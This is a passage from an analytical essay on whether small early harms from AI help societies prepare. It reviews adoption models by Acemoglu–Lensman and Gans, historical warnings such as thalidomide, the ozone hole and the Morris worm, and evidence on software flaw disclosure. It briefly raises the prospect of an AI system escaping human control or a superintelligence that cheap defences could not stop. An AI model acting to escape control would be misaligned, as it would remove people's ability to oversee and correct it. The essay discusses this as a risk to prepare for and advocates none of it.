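In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy with many sectors. Each can keep an old technology or switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses (a "disaster"), and some of the sectors using it may then be unable to switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove chatbots even after learning that they harm education.

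A planner who wants the best outcome for society as a whole decides when each sector should switch. For each sector, the planner compares the immediate gain from switching with

*μ* × *λ* × *η* × (the long-run loss from being stuck).

Here *μ* is the estimated chance that a disaster will ever happen, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were coming, and *η* is the chance that the sector could not switch back. Every year without a disaster lowers *μ*. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, *μ* starts at 20 percent, *λ* is 5 percent and *η* is 50 percent. *μ* falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. The planner adopts the new technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, and speeds up adoption as *μ* falls. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption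 takes about 40 years.

If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress calls for slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year and grows by 2.6 percent a year is equivalent to losing about 71 today. If the loss grows by 3.8 percent, the equivalent is 500. The benefits also grow faster, but most of them then lie so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices relatively little of their value.

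The case for delay depends on irreversibility. If every sector could always switch back, *η* would be zero and the planner would adopt the new technology as soon as it outperformed the old one. The result about faster progress also requires the damage in a sector to exceed the technology's output there. If the damage is smaller, the planner should adopt faster when progress is faster.

The most important assumption for the inoculation argument is that *μ* falls at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification because people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. But it means that people learn nothing extra from early use, so the model excludes the main benefit of early exposure. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption could help people learn, or could increase the risk, and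 suggest that future work consider experiments in a few sectors.

They also find that private firms adopt too quickly when they bear only part of the damage. AI-generated disinformation, for example, might be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A regulator can improve the outcome by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks small enough.

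### Learning by using AI

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, has the planner learn in a different way, by adopting AI. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the rate of adoption, so a planner learns nothing without adopting AI and learns the truth by adopting it fully. Gans ties learning to adoption because, he argues, many harms depend on how people behave. Laboratory tests that work for drugs cannot show how students and teachers will adjust to AI over several years.

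Suppose that fully adopted AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4. The planner values the second period at 90 percent of the first. The table shows how much AI the planner should adopt in the first period. The inputs are invented, and the results are calculated directly from the model's payoffs because some of the solutions printed in the 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors.

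| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning possible | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

At a 35 percent chance of harm, the planner expects to lose 0.4 in the first period. But the planner also has a 65 percent chance of learning that AI is safe and then gaining 1 in the second period, which is worth 0.585 at the start. The information justifies the early loss, provided the planner can abandon AI if it turns out to be harmful.

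If adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes an optimistic planner more cautious and can make a pessimistic one bolder. At 20 percent, the optimistic planner holds back from full adoption to avoid being stuck with a harmful technology. At 26 percent, the pessimistic planner adopts some AI, even though adopting none would be better if there were no chance to learn.

These results depend on the assumption that only use reveals harm. If laboratory work revealed it instead, the planner would have no reason to adopt AI early to learn about its harms. Gans argues persuasively that this assumption fits misinformation and education better than it fits drugs or building materials. But it fits some AI risks poorly. The AI Security Institute, for example, learned a good deal about cyberattacks from simulated networks.

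The model also supports the inoculation argument less than it first appears to. It has no separate weak form, because the damage depends only on how widely people use AI. To get a 50 percent chance of discovering a harm, the planner must accept half of the full damage. In the two-stage example, an early loss of 5 gave the same chance of discovering a danger that would later cause a loss of 100. The inoculation argument needs weak forms like that one, which are likely to reveal a danger while causing only a small share of the full harm. A full-scale trial of something that could kill millions of people could cause the harm it was meant to help prevent. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity.

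Gans's planner always acts on bad news when possible, so the third of the five conditions, that people respond, holds by assumption. Misuse is also harder to reverse than ordinary adoption. A school can stop using a chatbot, but a criminal does not want to stop, and a developer cannot recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded. The irreversible column applies to such models.

Gans advises something more cautious than full adoption. His Project Syndicate commentary, *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, calls for more small-scale experiments while it is still possible to limit the damage. Like Collingridge, he wants people to find ways to make adoption more reversible, possibly by reforming institutions and infrastructure.

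He also finds that when adoption is reversible and people learn by using AI, investing in harm reduction makes early learning less valuable, because there is less damage left to avoid. This complicates the case for early exposure, since a society that builds good defences based on forecasts has less to gain from encountering a weak form of the capability.

### Giving defenders a head start

Gans (2026), in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, considers a compromise between releasing an AI model and withholding it. In the paper's scenario, a bank and an attacker both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs to find only one. A policymaker can give the bank access to the AI model before the attacker gets it, and decide how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

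Liability gives the bank a reason to use its head start to make repairs. But making the bank liable for all the harm is not always best, because an attacker who expects repairs will hurry to find a flaw first. Suppose stricter liability makes the bank spend an extra 3 on defence, which would reduce expected harm by 5 if the attacker's behaviour didn't change. If the attacker's hurry raises expected harm by 3, the bank has spent 3 to prevent harm worth 2. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Gans's conclusion that partial liability is sometimes better.

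A longer head start makes strong liability more useful because the bank can do more of its repairs before the attacker gets access to the model. In the main case Gans analyses, where the bank's initial exposure is small, full liability is best if the head start is long enough. But keeping the model from other users is also costly, which can justify a shorter head start with partial liability. Depending on the costs and benefits, the best policy may be to withhold the model, give defenders early access or release it to everyone immediately. If AI makes both sides better at finding flaws, early access for defenders is the best policy in more circumstances, but the best head start is not necessarily longer.

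The finding about partial liability depends on an attacker who anticipates repairs and reacts to them, and neither of the two adoption models includes an actor who does anything similar. The benefit of the head start depends on denying the attacker access, which Anthropic's Project Glasswing tried to do by giving selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Downloadable models trail the frontier by only a few months in cyber tests, so a developer probably can't maintain such an advantage for long.

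Giving defenders a head start, where it works, is better than ordinary early exposure because they can practise with the capability before anyone suffers a loss. It is less useful when the potential victims are millions of people answering their phones, since a developer can't give all of them early access without also giving it to criminals.

### When competing companies choose the date

In these models, a planner or policymaker makes the important decisions, but in practice competing companies usually decide when to release AI. Qi's preliminary paper *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026) models two companies whose systems become better and safer with longer development. The first to release wins the larger share of the market, so both release earlier than would be best for society.

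A compulsory waiting period makes matters worse in this model. Suppose both companies would have released their systems in month 10, and a regulator requires them to wait three months after declaring a system finished. They declare it finished in month 7 and still release in month 10, but with three months' less development. This result depends on companies not improving the system during the wait. A minimum safety standard avoids the problem because declaring a system finished sooner does not help a company meet it.

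Qi's conclusion that early release is harmful follows largely from the assumption that systems get safer with development. The inoculation argument rests on nearly the opposite assumption, that an early version does less harm because it can do less. Both can be true of the same system, since more development may stop a chatbot from giving dangerous medical advice while also making it more useful to a hacker. Qi's model is therefore better suited to accidents than to misuse.

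### Values nobody has measured

The models help identify which facts matter, such as whether harm becomes visible only through use, whether people can undo their early choices and how quickly the damage grows, but they don't supply those facts. Acemoglu and Lensman chose a 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling the median estimate of about 10 percent for existential risk in a survey of AI experts. They simply assumed a 50 percent chance that a sector could not switch back. If that chance were 10 percent and everything else in their slower-growth example stayed the same, their formula would give full adoption after about 22 years instead of 43. A regulator could not use the model to set a date without a much better estimate of this probability.

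Neither adoption model includes pull-forward. Acemoglu and Lensman fix the technology's rate of improvement, and in Gans's model the technology does not improve. In the two-stage example, pull-forward would leave less time to correct a mistake. This would have much the same effect as raising the chance that entrenchment blocks correction, so an early release that seemed to gain 6 could gain much less, or do harm.

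Records of governments and industries trying to give up a technology after discovering that it was dangerous could at least narrow the range of estimates for entrenchment. But the successful attempts may mostly have involved technologies with good substitutes, and a general-purpose AI system that a whole economy relies on may have no equally good substitute.

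## What governments did after warnings in other fields

Other technologies have a longer history of warnings than AI, and governments have acted on some of those warnings and wasted others. This history is mainly evidence about the third of the five conditions, that people respond. It also provides a few tests of the fourth, that the response works against the larger danger that comes later.

### Focusing events

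Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden disaster that pushes an issue up the political agenda. It comes from John Kingdon's theory of how the US Congress takes up issues. In his account, problems, proposed solutions and the political mood develop largely independently. A new law becomes likely when somebody connects the three, and a disaster can briefly make that possible.

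Thomas Birkland of North Carolina State University narrowed the idea so he could test it. He defined a potential focusing event as one that is rare and harmful, affects a particular community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), he studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most such events change which issues dominate debate in their field.

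Birkland has revised his earlier view that a disaster makes its causes clearer, so that policymakers learn from it and repair what went wrong. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. Aviation security experts already knew that weapons could get through airport checkpoints and that cockpits did not lock, and the hijackers exploited both weaknesses. But one of the first major laws to follow was the Patriot Act, a bundle of criminal justice and intelligence measures, many of which the political right had wanted for years. The commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year after they happened.

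Birkland concludes that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not guarantee any change. If he is right, the small losses that the inoculation argument relies on may well lead to laws, but the content of those laws will depend heavily on what people had already drafted.

### Thalidomide

Thalidomide, a sedative that many women took during pregnancy, caused more than 10,000 birth defects worldwide, according to *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. When a company applied to sell it in the United States, the drug was already approved in Canada and 20 European and African countries, according to Clarke's *50 Years Ago*. Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence of safety until researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to the defects. Even so, about 20,000 American patients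 had taken it in an unregulated trial by 1962.

President Kennedy signed a new drug law on 10 October 1962, within 11 months of thalidomide's withdrawal in Germany. Congress could act quickly because Senator Estes Kefauver, who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, had been working on drug legislation since before the scandal. The FDA credits the near disaster with helping to pass the pending bill.

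The law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe, and to report problems after it went on sale. Proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked as a sedative. The law was better suited to keeping ineffective drugs off the market. A later FDA review found that about a third of the new drugs the agency had approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective. The agency was still using the law's safeguards 50 years later, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*.

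The response to an earlier disaster fitted thalidomide much better. In 1937 a liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to show the FDA that new drugs were safe before selling them. That law gave Kelsey the power to refuse thalidomide. As a student she had worked in the laboratory that investigated the elixir. Few examples fit the inoculation argument better, since a limited disaster led to a rule that helped prevent a much larger one two decades later.

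### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its cooling and partly melted. It released too little radiation to have a measurable effect on health, but about 140,000 people left the area. A presidential commission reported that October, and the federal regulator then demanded better operator training and emergency planning. In December the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which still inspects plants and compares their performance.

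AI Impacts notes that before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US utilities had already cancelled many planned nuclear plants and safety rules were already getting stricter, though people often blame the accident for ending the construction of new reactors. Birkland cites research that dates the collapse of nuclear power's political support to 1974. He also describes how the industry presented the accident as a success because backup systems had prevented anything worse, which shows that people can take a near miss as evidence of safety rather than danger.

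The next major accident happened seven years later at Chernobyl, in a Soviet reactor of a different design. American training rules could not have prevented it. The American institute became a model for a worldwide association of nuclear operators after Chernobyl, so the American response helped other countries only after the larger disaster.

### The ozone hole

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans four years later, but the chemical industry resisted wider limits. In May 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. Twenty-eight months later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs.

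Countries signed the Vienna Convention, a framework for cooperation on ozone, in March 1985, two months before the British team published its findings, so AI Impacts is wrong to also list the convention as a result of the discovery. Diplomats already had a forum for negotiations when the hole became news. By the time of the Montreal talks, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had also stopped opposing international limits, and it could expect to sell substitutes.

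The first version of the protocol would have cut CFC production by only about half. Later amendments turned the cut into a phase-out, and countries have now eliminated about 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990. The response fitted the later danger because the ozone hole and the wider loss that scientists feared had the same cause, which is uncommon.

### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. He had not meant it to do damage, but it infected many machines repeatedly and slowed them until they were useless. By a rough estimate at the time, it reached 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of the internet. Administrators struggled to share repairs, partly because some had disconnected from the network they would have used to communicate.

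Within weeks, the research agency DARPA funded a Computer Emergency Response Team at Carnegie Mellon University. The team gave administrators somewhere to report attacks and get advice. It later helped to develop coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public. The team is still running, and many countries have set up similar ones.

The team did not stop programmers from making the same kinds of mistake. One of the flaws Morris used was a buffer overflow, which lets an attacker take control of a program by sending it more data than it has room for. In January 2003 a worm called Slammer used another buffer overflow to reach most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes. No emergency team could have responded in that time. Microsoft had published a fix six months earlier, but many administrators had not installed it. The response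 to the Morris worm had improved communication between defenders, but by 2003 communication was no longer the main problem.

### Long-Term Capital Management

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), an American hedge fund, had borrowed so heavily by the start of 1998 that it held more than $25 of assets for every dollar of its own. It also held derivatives, contracts whose value depends on other prices, with a face value of more than $1 trillion. When Russia defaulted on its debt that August, LTCM lost most of its capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden collapse would spread to the fund's lenders, so it brought them together, and 14 of them put $3.6 billion into the fund.

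The warning was highly relevant to the crisis of 2008, which also involved heavy borrowing and privately traded derivatives. In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the agency that regulated futures trading, had already asked whether such derivatives needed stricter rules. Congress responded in October, weeks after the rescue, by temporarily forbidding her agency to write any such rules. In 2000 Congress exempted most of these contracts from regulation.

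Banks became more careful about lending to hedge funds, but the institutions at the centre of the 2008 crisis were mainly banks, mortgage lenders and the insurer AIG. Congress brought most of the derivatives market under regulation in 2010, after the crisis. The rescue may have made matters worse by showing that a large failure could end without much damage to anyone outside the fund.

### SARS, MERS and COVID-19

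SARS, a severe respiratory disease, infected about 8,000 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. South Korea had only a handful of cases and no deaths, and it set up a disease control agency soon afterwards. But when a traveller brought in MERS, a related disease, in 2015, the government handled it badly. Officials at first refused to name the affected hospitals, and the disease spread through them to 186 people, 38 of whom died.

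South Korea then strengthened the agency, gave investigators access to phone and payment records for tracing contacts, and created a fast way to approve diagnostic tests in an emergency. It found its first case of COVID-19 on 20 January 2020 and approved a commercial test on 4 February. The United States found its first case at almost the same time, but its official test was faulty, and the FDA did not let most laboratories use their own until 29 February. By the end of 2020 COVID-19 had killed about 18 people per million in South Korea and more than 1,000 per million in the United States.

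Including other countries makes the comparison less clear. New Zealand had no serious outbreak of either earlier disease, yet it lost only about five people per million to COVID-19 in 2020, helped by its isolation and strict border controls. Canada had the worst SARS outbreak outside Asia, with 44 deaths, and created a national public health agency in response. It still lost about 410 people per million. In 2019, months before COVID-19 appeared, it had thrown away about two million expired masks. South Korea's outbreak came less than five years before COVID-19 arrived, while Canada's came almost 17 years before. Two cases are too few to establish that this timing caused the difference in deaths, but the difference is what one would expect if preparation lapses.

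### Why some warnings worked

The amount of harm does not reliably predict the response. Three Mile Island killed nobody but changed how the nuclear industry trained its staff, and most of thalidomide's victims lived outside the country that passed the best-known law in response. This gives some support to the inoculation argument, which depends on small losses being enough to prompt change.

A ready proposal helped in several of the successful cases. Kefauver had a bill and the ozone negotiators had a forum. Born also had a proposal but lost. The outcome seems to have depended partly on who stood to lose money. DuPont could expect to make money from replacing CFCs, whereas derivatives dealers expected to lose money under stricter rules and had powerful allies. AI companies probably resemble the dealers when it comes to limits on development, and DuPont when it comes to defences they could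 sell.

Permanent organisations helped to keep a response going, although Canada's stockpile shows that they can neglect their work. They also didn't guarantee that the response would fit the next danger. The safety review introduced in 1938 worked against thalidomide because it covered all new drugs, not just liquid medicines containing one poison. After LTCM, banks became more cautious about hedge funds, but the next crisis came from elsewhere.

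### Five preconditions for international action

Addressing some dangers requires agreement between countries. Analysts of AI governance have studied cases like these and proposed five preconditions for a warning to lead to such an agreement: an existing institution with the expertise and standing to bring countries together, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, aligned political interests, and a ready solution. The table applies these preconditions to the six cases, though several entries are matters of judgement.

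| Warning | Institution | Clear cause | Cross-border harm | Aligned politics | Ready solution | International result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | Weak | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Voluntary drug monitoring |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly | Voluntary plant reviews |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Not fully | Yes | Yes | Yes | Binding treaty |
| Morris worm | No | Yes | Little | Unclear | Partly | Voluntary network of response teams |
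| LTCM | Yes | Yes | Some | No | Disputed | Guidance for banks |
| SARS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Binding health regulations |

The list of preconditions fits these cases fairly well. The ozone hole and SARS, the two warnings that led to binding rules, met most of the preconditions. When SARS appeared, countries had been discussing a revision of the international health regulations since 1995. Chernobyl also fits. Its fallout crossed Europe, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose members included both sides in the Cold War, helped countries agree on two treaties about nuclear accidents within five months.

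A clear cause may be less important than the list suggests. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still flying the missions that tied the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs. It was enough that governments had good reason to suspect CFCs and could tighten the treaty later.

The list omits whether a country can protect itself by acting alone. Thalidomide harmed people in many countries, and its cause and remedy were clear, but there was no treaty because each country could protect its own people by regulating its own market. No country could protect the ozone layer above it by restricting only its own CFCs. A voice-cloning scam is more like thalidomide in this respect, since a bank can improve its checks without waiting for foreign banks. An AI system that could escape human control is more like CFCs, because one country's restraint would not protect it from a system built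 in another.

Six cases are also far too few to test five preconditions. If each precondition is either present or absent, there are 32 possible combinations, and the table can cover at most six. "Aligned politics" is particularly hard to judge without knowing the outcome. The Reagan administration ended up supporting a strong ozone treaty, but anyone writing in 1985 might well have predicted that it would block one because it disliked regulation.

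### The warnings nobody remembers

Famous warnings are a biased sample. Hardly anyone outside the nuclear industry has heard of the incident at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in September 1977, 18 months before Three Mile Island. A valve stuck open, and operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve in time. At least one engineer at the company that had designed both reactors urged it to send clearer instructions to operators. The incident offered almost everything one could want from a weak form of the danger, but the company did not send the instructions before a valve stuck in the same way at Three Mile Island.

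Suppose governments act on 10 of 100 warnings, and historians remember nine of those 10 but only 18 of the 90 ignored ones. The history books would then contain 27 warnings, a third of which had led to action, although governments acted on only one in ten. The bias can also run the other way, and nobody knows which effect is larger. People remember an ignored warning when a catastrophe follows, as with LTCM, and forget a successful repair because nothing happened afterwards.

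The essayist Gwern makes a related complaint about AI, that people count an event as a warning shot only if it convinces them of the danger. Defining a warning shot as an event that *could* prompt action avoids this circularity in principle, but anyone collecting examples will still find the ones that did prompt action first. Birkland admits that his own theory has a similar limit, because researchers using it can tell how much attention an event attracted only in retrospect.

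### The argument from COVID-19

Pessimists about AI warnings usually cite COVID-19 first. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) puts the pandemic's toll at 15 million to 35 million extra deaths and finds that societies have since taken surprisingly few steps to prepare for another, such as stockpiling protective equipment or cleaning indoor air.

The website If Anyone Builds It focuses on gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Few scientists do this work, and the site considers its benefits negligible. It argues that even a small chance that a laboratory accident caused the Covid-19 pandemic should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. By August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding such research, but there was little or no global coordination. Pessimists argue that if governments cannot restrict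 a small field with little money behind it after millions of deaths, they are unlikely to restrict a huge and profitable industry because of a danger that is harder to explain.

Governments' failure to restrict gain-of-function research after COVID-19 is a good argument against expecting a ban to follow automatically from a disaster. It is weaker evidence about governments in general, because they can be good at one task and bad at another. The same governments paid for vaccines that were ready within a year. The origin of COVID-19 also remains in dispute, so opponents of restrictions could deny that the research played any part in it. South Korea learned a great deal from its 2015 MERS outbreak, which killed 38 people.

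Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. In *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a warning succeeds if it turns people against further AI development and fails if the response goes into resilience instead. By that standard, a cyberattack that led every water company to install better AI defences would be a failed warning, though the inoculation argument would count the same outcome as close to ideal. Both judgements could be right, since those defences would do little against a superintelligence.

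The same post compares two cyberattacks that did not involve AI. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine for a few hours, and few people outside the security field took much notice. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and drivers queued for petrol. The Ukrainian attack was more sophisticated and did more physical damage, but the American one had far more public impact. If the public responds to queues and not to technical progress, it may ignore the weak forms of a capability that experts learn most from.

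If Anyone Builds It also doubts that AI developers could learn enough from a disaster. In 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three astronauts. NASA concluded that damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line had probably started the fire and that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI model misbehaves, developers usually cannot find the cause this way, so they retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare. This is a serious problem for making models safe, but it matters less for adaptation, because a bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity without knowing how a voice-cloning model works.

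### Prepared minds

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think warnings can work only on people who already understand what they are seeing. If an AI system running hospital equipment caused several thousand deaths in intensive care, one hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update. By the time investigators found the real cause, many people would have settled on a different explanation or lost interest. On this view, the release of ChatGPT was a good warning for people who had firm beliefs about what computers could not do, because they noticed at once that those beliefs were wrong.

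If Anyone Builds It draws a similar lesson from the invasion of Iraq. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the Iraqi government, and they used the September 11 attacks to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. This matches Birkland's finding about the Patriot Act. Preparation makes a response more likely without making it more appropriate. The precedent is uncomfortable because the best-prepared people after an AI disaster might be lobbyists who want less regulation.

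The claim also risks becoming impossible to refute, since anyone can explain a failed warning by saying that people were not prepared enough. It is more useful as a prediction that groups with a published explanation and a drafted policy before an event should get more of what they want after it. Kefauver's success supports that prediction, but Born's failure counts against it.

### Whether a disaster is necessary

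In August 2026, some people worried about AI gave another reply, that governments do not need a disaster to act. Concern about AI had grown quickly that year, and job losses might create political pressure even if no AI system ever went out of control. Most past disasters left politicians personally safe, so they could wait for a public outcry. An AI that might kill everyone threatens politicians too, and once they understood that, they should treat it like a possible war.

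If this is right, one of the inoculation argument's main assumptions, that people act on losses and ignore forecasts, is wrong. In the earlier notation, *b*, the rate at which society prepares before it has seen a weak form, would be higher than the argument's defenders think. Society would then lose more preparation for each month by which an early release hastened the strong form, so a smaller speed-up would be enough to make the release not worthwhile.

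The reply's main precedent is nuclear weapons, which governments did take seriously before anyone had detonated one, but this precedent is not very reassuring. Physicists warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that a nuclear bomb might be possible, and the American government eventually responded by building one. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted nuclear disarmament, but they could not agree on how to do it and built thousands more bombs. A government that believes a forecast about superintelligence might likewise decide that it has to be the first to build it.

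The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 are more encouraging examples, because governments agreed to limits without waiting for a disaster. But the countries that signed them gave up things they could not yet do or did not much want, whereas governments already want a great deal from AI.

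## What publishing software flaws did to attacks and repairs

Computer security has many thousands of small cases to study, while historians of disasters have a few dozen famous ones. Most known flaws have a record of when somebody reported them and when the software's maker (the vendor) issued a repair, called a patch. Some also have counts of attacks before and after. Publishing a flaw exposes people to a danger in the hope that they will respond, so these records are the best-measured evidence on whether exposure makes a system stronger.

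### Three policies

Supporters of full disclosure publish a flaw as soon as they find it, sometimes with working attack code. They argue that vendors neglect private reports and that users can't protect themselves from flaws they don't know about. Supporters of secrecy reply that most attackers don't know about the flaws either. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the vendor is told first, usually with a deadline after which the flaw is published. CERT/CC, the emergency team founded after the Morris worm, normally allows 45 days, and Google's Project Zero usually allows 90.

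Choosing between these policies requires knowing how much publication speeds up repairs and how many extra attacks it causes.

### Faster repairs and faster attacks

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) estimates the first of these effects from the records of CERT and the website SecurityFocus. Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor would otherwise have a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch each day, disclosure would raise its chance of releasing one within 30 days from 26 to about 53 percent. Vendors also responded faster to more severe flaws.

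The size of the effect is uncertain because people choose which flaws to publish. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) plotted the study's data and found that vendors took longer to repair publicly disclosed flaws than those reported only to them. The post suggested this was because researchers keep the most dangerous flaws private and vendors repair those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concluded that private reporting delayed patches by about 35 percent. But this conclusion seems to be backwards, since a positive coefficient in this kind of model means a quicker repair. The model also fitted the data poorly, so the result is a reason to be less confident in the original estimate but not good evidence that publication slows repairs.

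*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) measured attacks using 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users. The study recorded their traffic in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003, searched it for attempts to exploit 328 flaws, and found attacks on only 44 of them.

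The paper then compares changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret. By this comparison, publishing an average flaw added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching an already public flaw removed 0.48. But the calculation appears to contain a sign error. Between the third and fourth periods, attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day to 0.28, and the paper's table lists this as a rise of 1.96. Correcting the sign reduces the estimated effect of publication to about 0.25 and the effect of patching to almost nothing. The paper's other statistical models give conflicting results for patching. In one, attacks rise slightly after a patch, but in another, which accounts for the time since publication, they fall steeply.

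In the same study, when a vendor published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days for a flaw published without a patch. Arora and colleagues infer that a patch helps attackers work out how to exploit the flaw. If so, a patch protects people who install it promptly but puts everyone else in more danger. The Slammer worm did its damage on computers whose owners had not installed an available patch.

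*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster and reach more of the potential targets than limited disclosure did. Together with the evidence on repairs, this favours coordinated disclosure, which puts vendors under pressure without telling every attacker at once. The equivalent for AI is giving defenders a head start.

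### Whether flaws run out

A patch stops even skilled attackers from using the repaired flaw, but they can look for another. Repairs prompted by weak attackers therefore help against strong ones only if they leave noticeably fewer flaws to find. This is a measurable version of the fourth condition, that the response also works against the strong form.

Eric Rescorla, a security consultant, doubted that it held. Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004) considers a well-meaning researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If the researcher discloses it, attackers learn of it too and do damage *C*<sub>pub</sub> before everyone has installed the patch. If the researcher says nothing, there is no damage unless a criminal finds the same flaw, which happens with probability *p*. The criminal then does some extra damage in secret, *C*<sub>priv</sub>, before the flaw becomes public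 anyway. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

*p* × (*C*<sub>priv</sub> + *C*<sub>pub</sub>) > *C*<sub>pub</sub>.

If the secret attacks would do 20 units of damage and the public ones 100, *p* has to be above 83 percent.

Nobody can observe *p* directly, so Rescorla looked at whether discoveries slow down as software ages. If they do, the stock of flaws is limited and somebody else has a fair chance of finding any particular one; otherwise, the stock is effectively endless and *p* is very small. He examined four operating systems, with between 39 and 111 known flaws each, and found no clear decline in the rate of discovery. He also grouped 1,391 flaws from many programs by when they first appeared, and found a clear decline for only one of the four years he tested, 1999. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery. The data don't establish that the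 rate was constant, however, because a moderate decline would be hard to detect with so few flaws.

In one reply on the security mailing list Bugtraq, Whelan (2004) compared finding flaws to bailing out a leaking boat, which is worth doing even if the water doesn't go down. The analogy suits software in general, because new versions keep adding flaws. But it doesn't rebut Rescorla's analysis of the four operating systems, which followed single versions whose flaws were all present at release.

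Thor Lancelot Simon raised a better objection on another mailing list. In his experience, different people tended to find the same flaws, which would make *p* higher than Rescorla's method implied. Rescorla answered that the question was open and needed more study. The objection may be stronger now that people search for flaws with AI, because a defender and a criminal who run the same model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws.

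### Evidence from OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* (2006) tested Rescorla's doubt on better data. It studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long prioritized security, and used the full history of its code to work out when each flaw had appeared. Of the 140 flaws reported over seven and a half years, 87 were already present in the earliest version studied.

Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. A statistical model fitted to the dates estimated that the rate fell from about one report every 20 days to one every 42, and that people had found roughly two thirds of the old flaws by the end. Progress was still slow, and half of the old flaws that people eventually reported took more than 2.6 years to come to light. In a note added to his earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social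 Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment says that the larger data set showed the decline starting later and proceeding more slowly than he had first estimated.

Ozment and Schechter could not measure how hard people were searching for flaws. If researchers had lost interest in OpenBSD, reports would have fallen even if plenty of flaws remained. Reports could also rise while software was getting safer. After Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was discovered in 2014, many more people examined that software, which could have increased reports even as it became safer.

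A follow-up with much more data supports the main finding. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* by Shi, Zou and colleagues covers 263 flaws in OpenBSD from 1998 to 2020 and 1,630 in the Firefox web browser from 2011 to 2020. Both programs became more secure, but their developers did not necessarily write safer new code. The improvement came from repairing code that stayed in use, so it may not carry over when a product changes completely. At the end of Ozment and Schechter's study, at least 61 percent of OpenBSD's code was unchanged from the starting version.

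Rescorla was therefore probably wrong about well-maintained software, though he was right to ask for evidence. Over several years, exposure can make a program harder to attack if its developers care about security and keep most of the code.

### Why software is easier to repair

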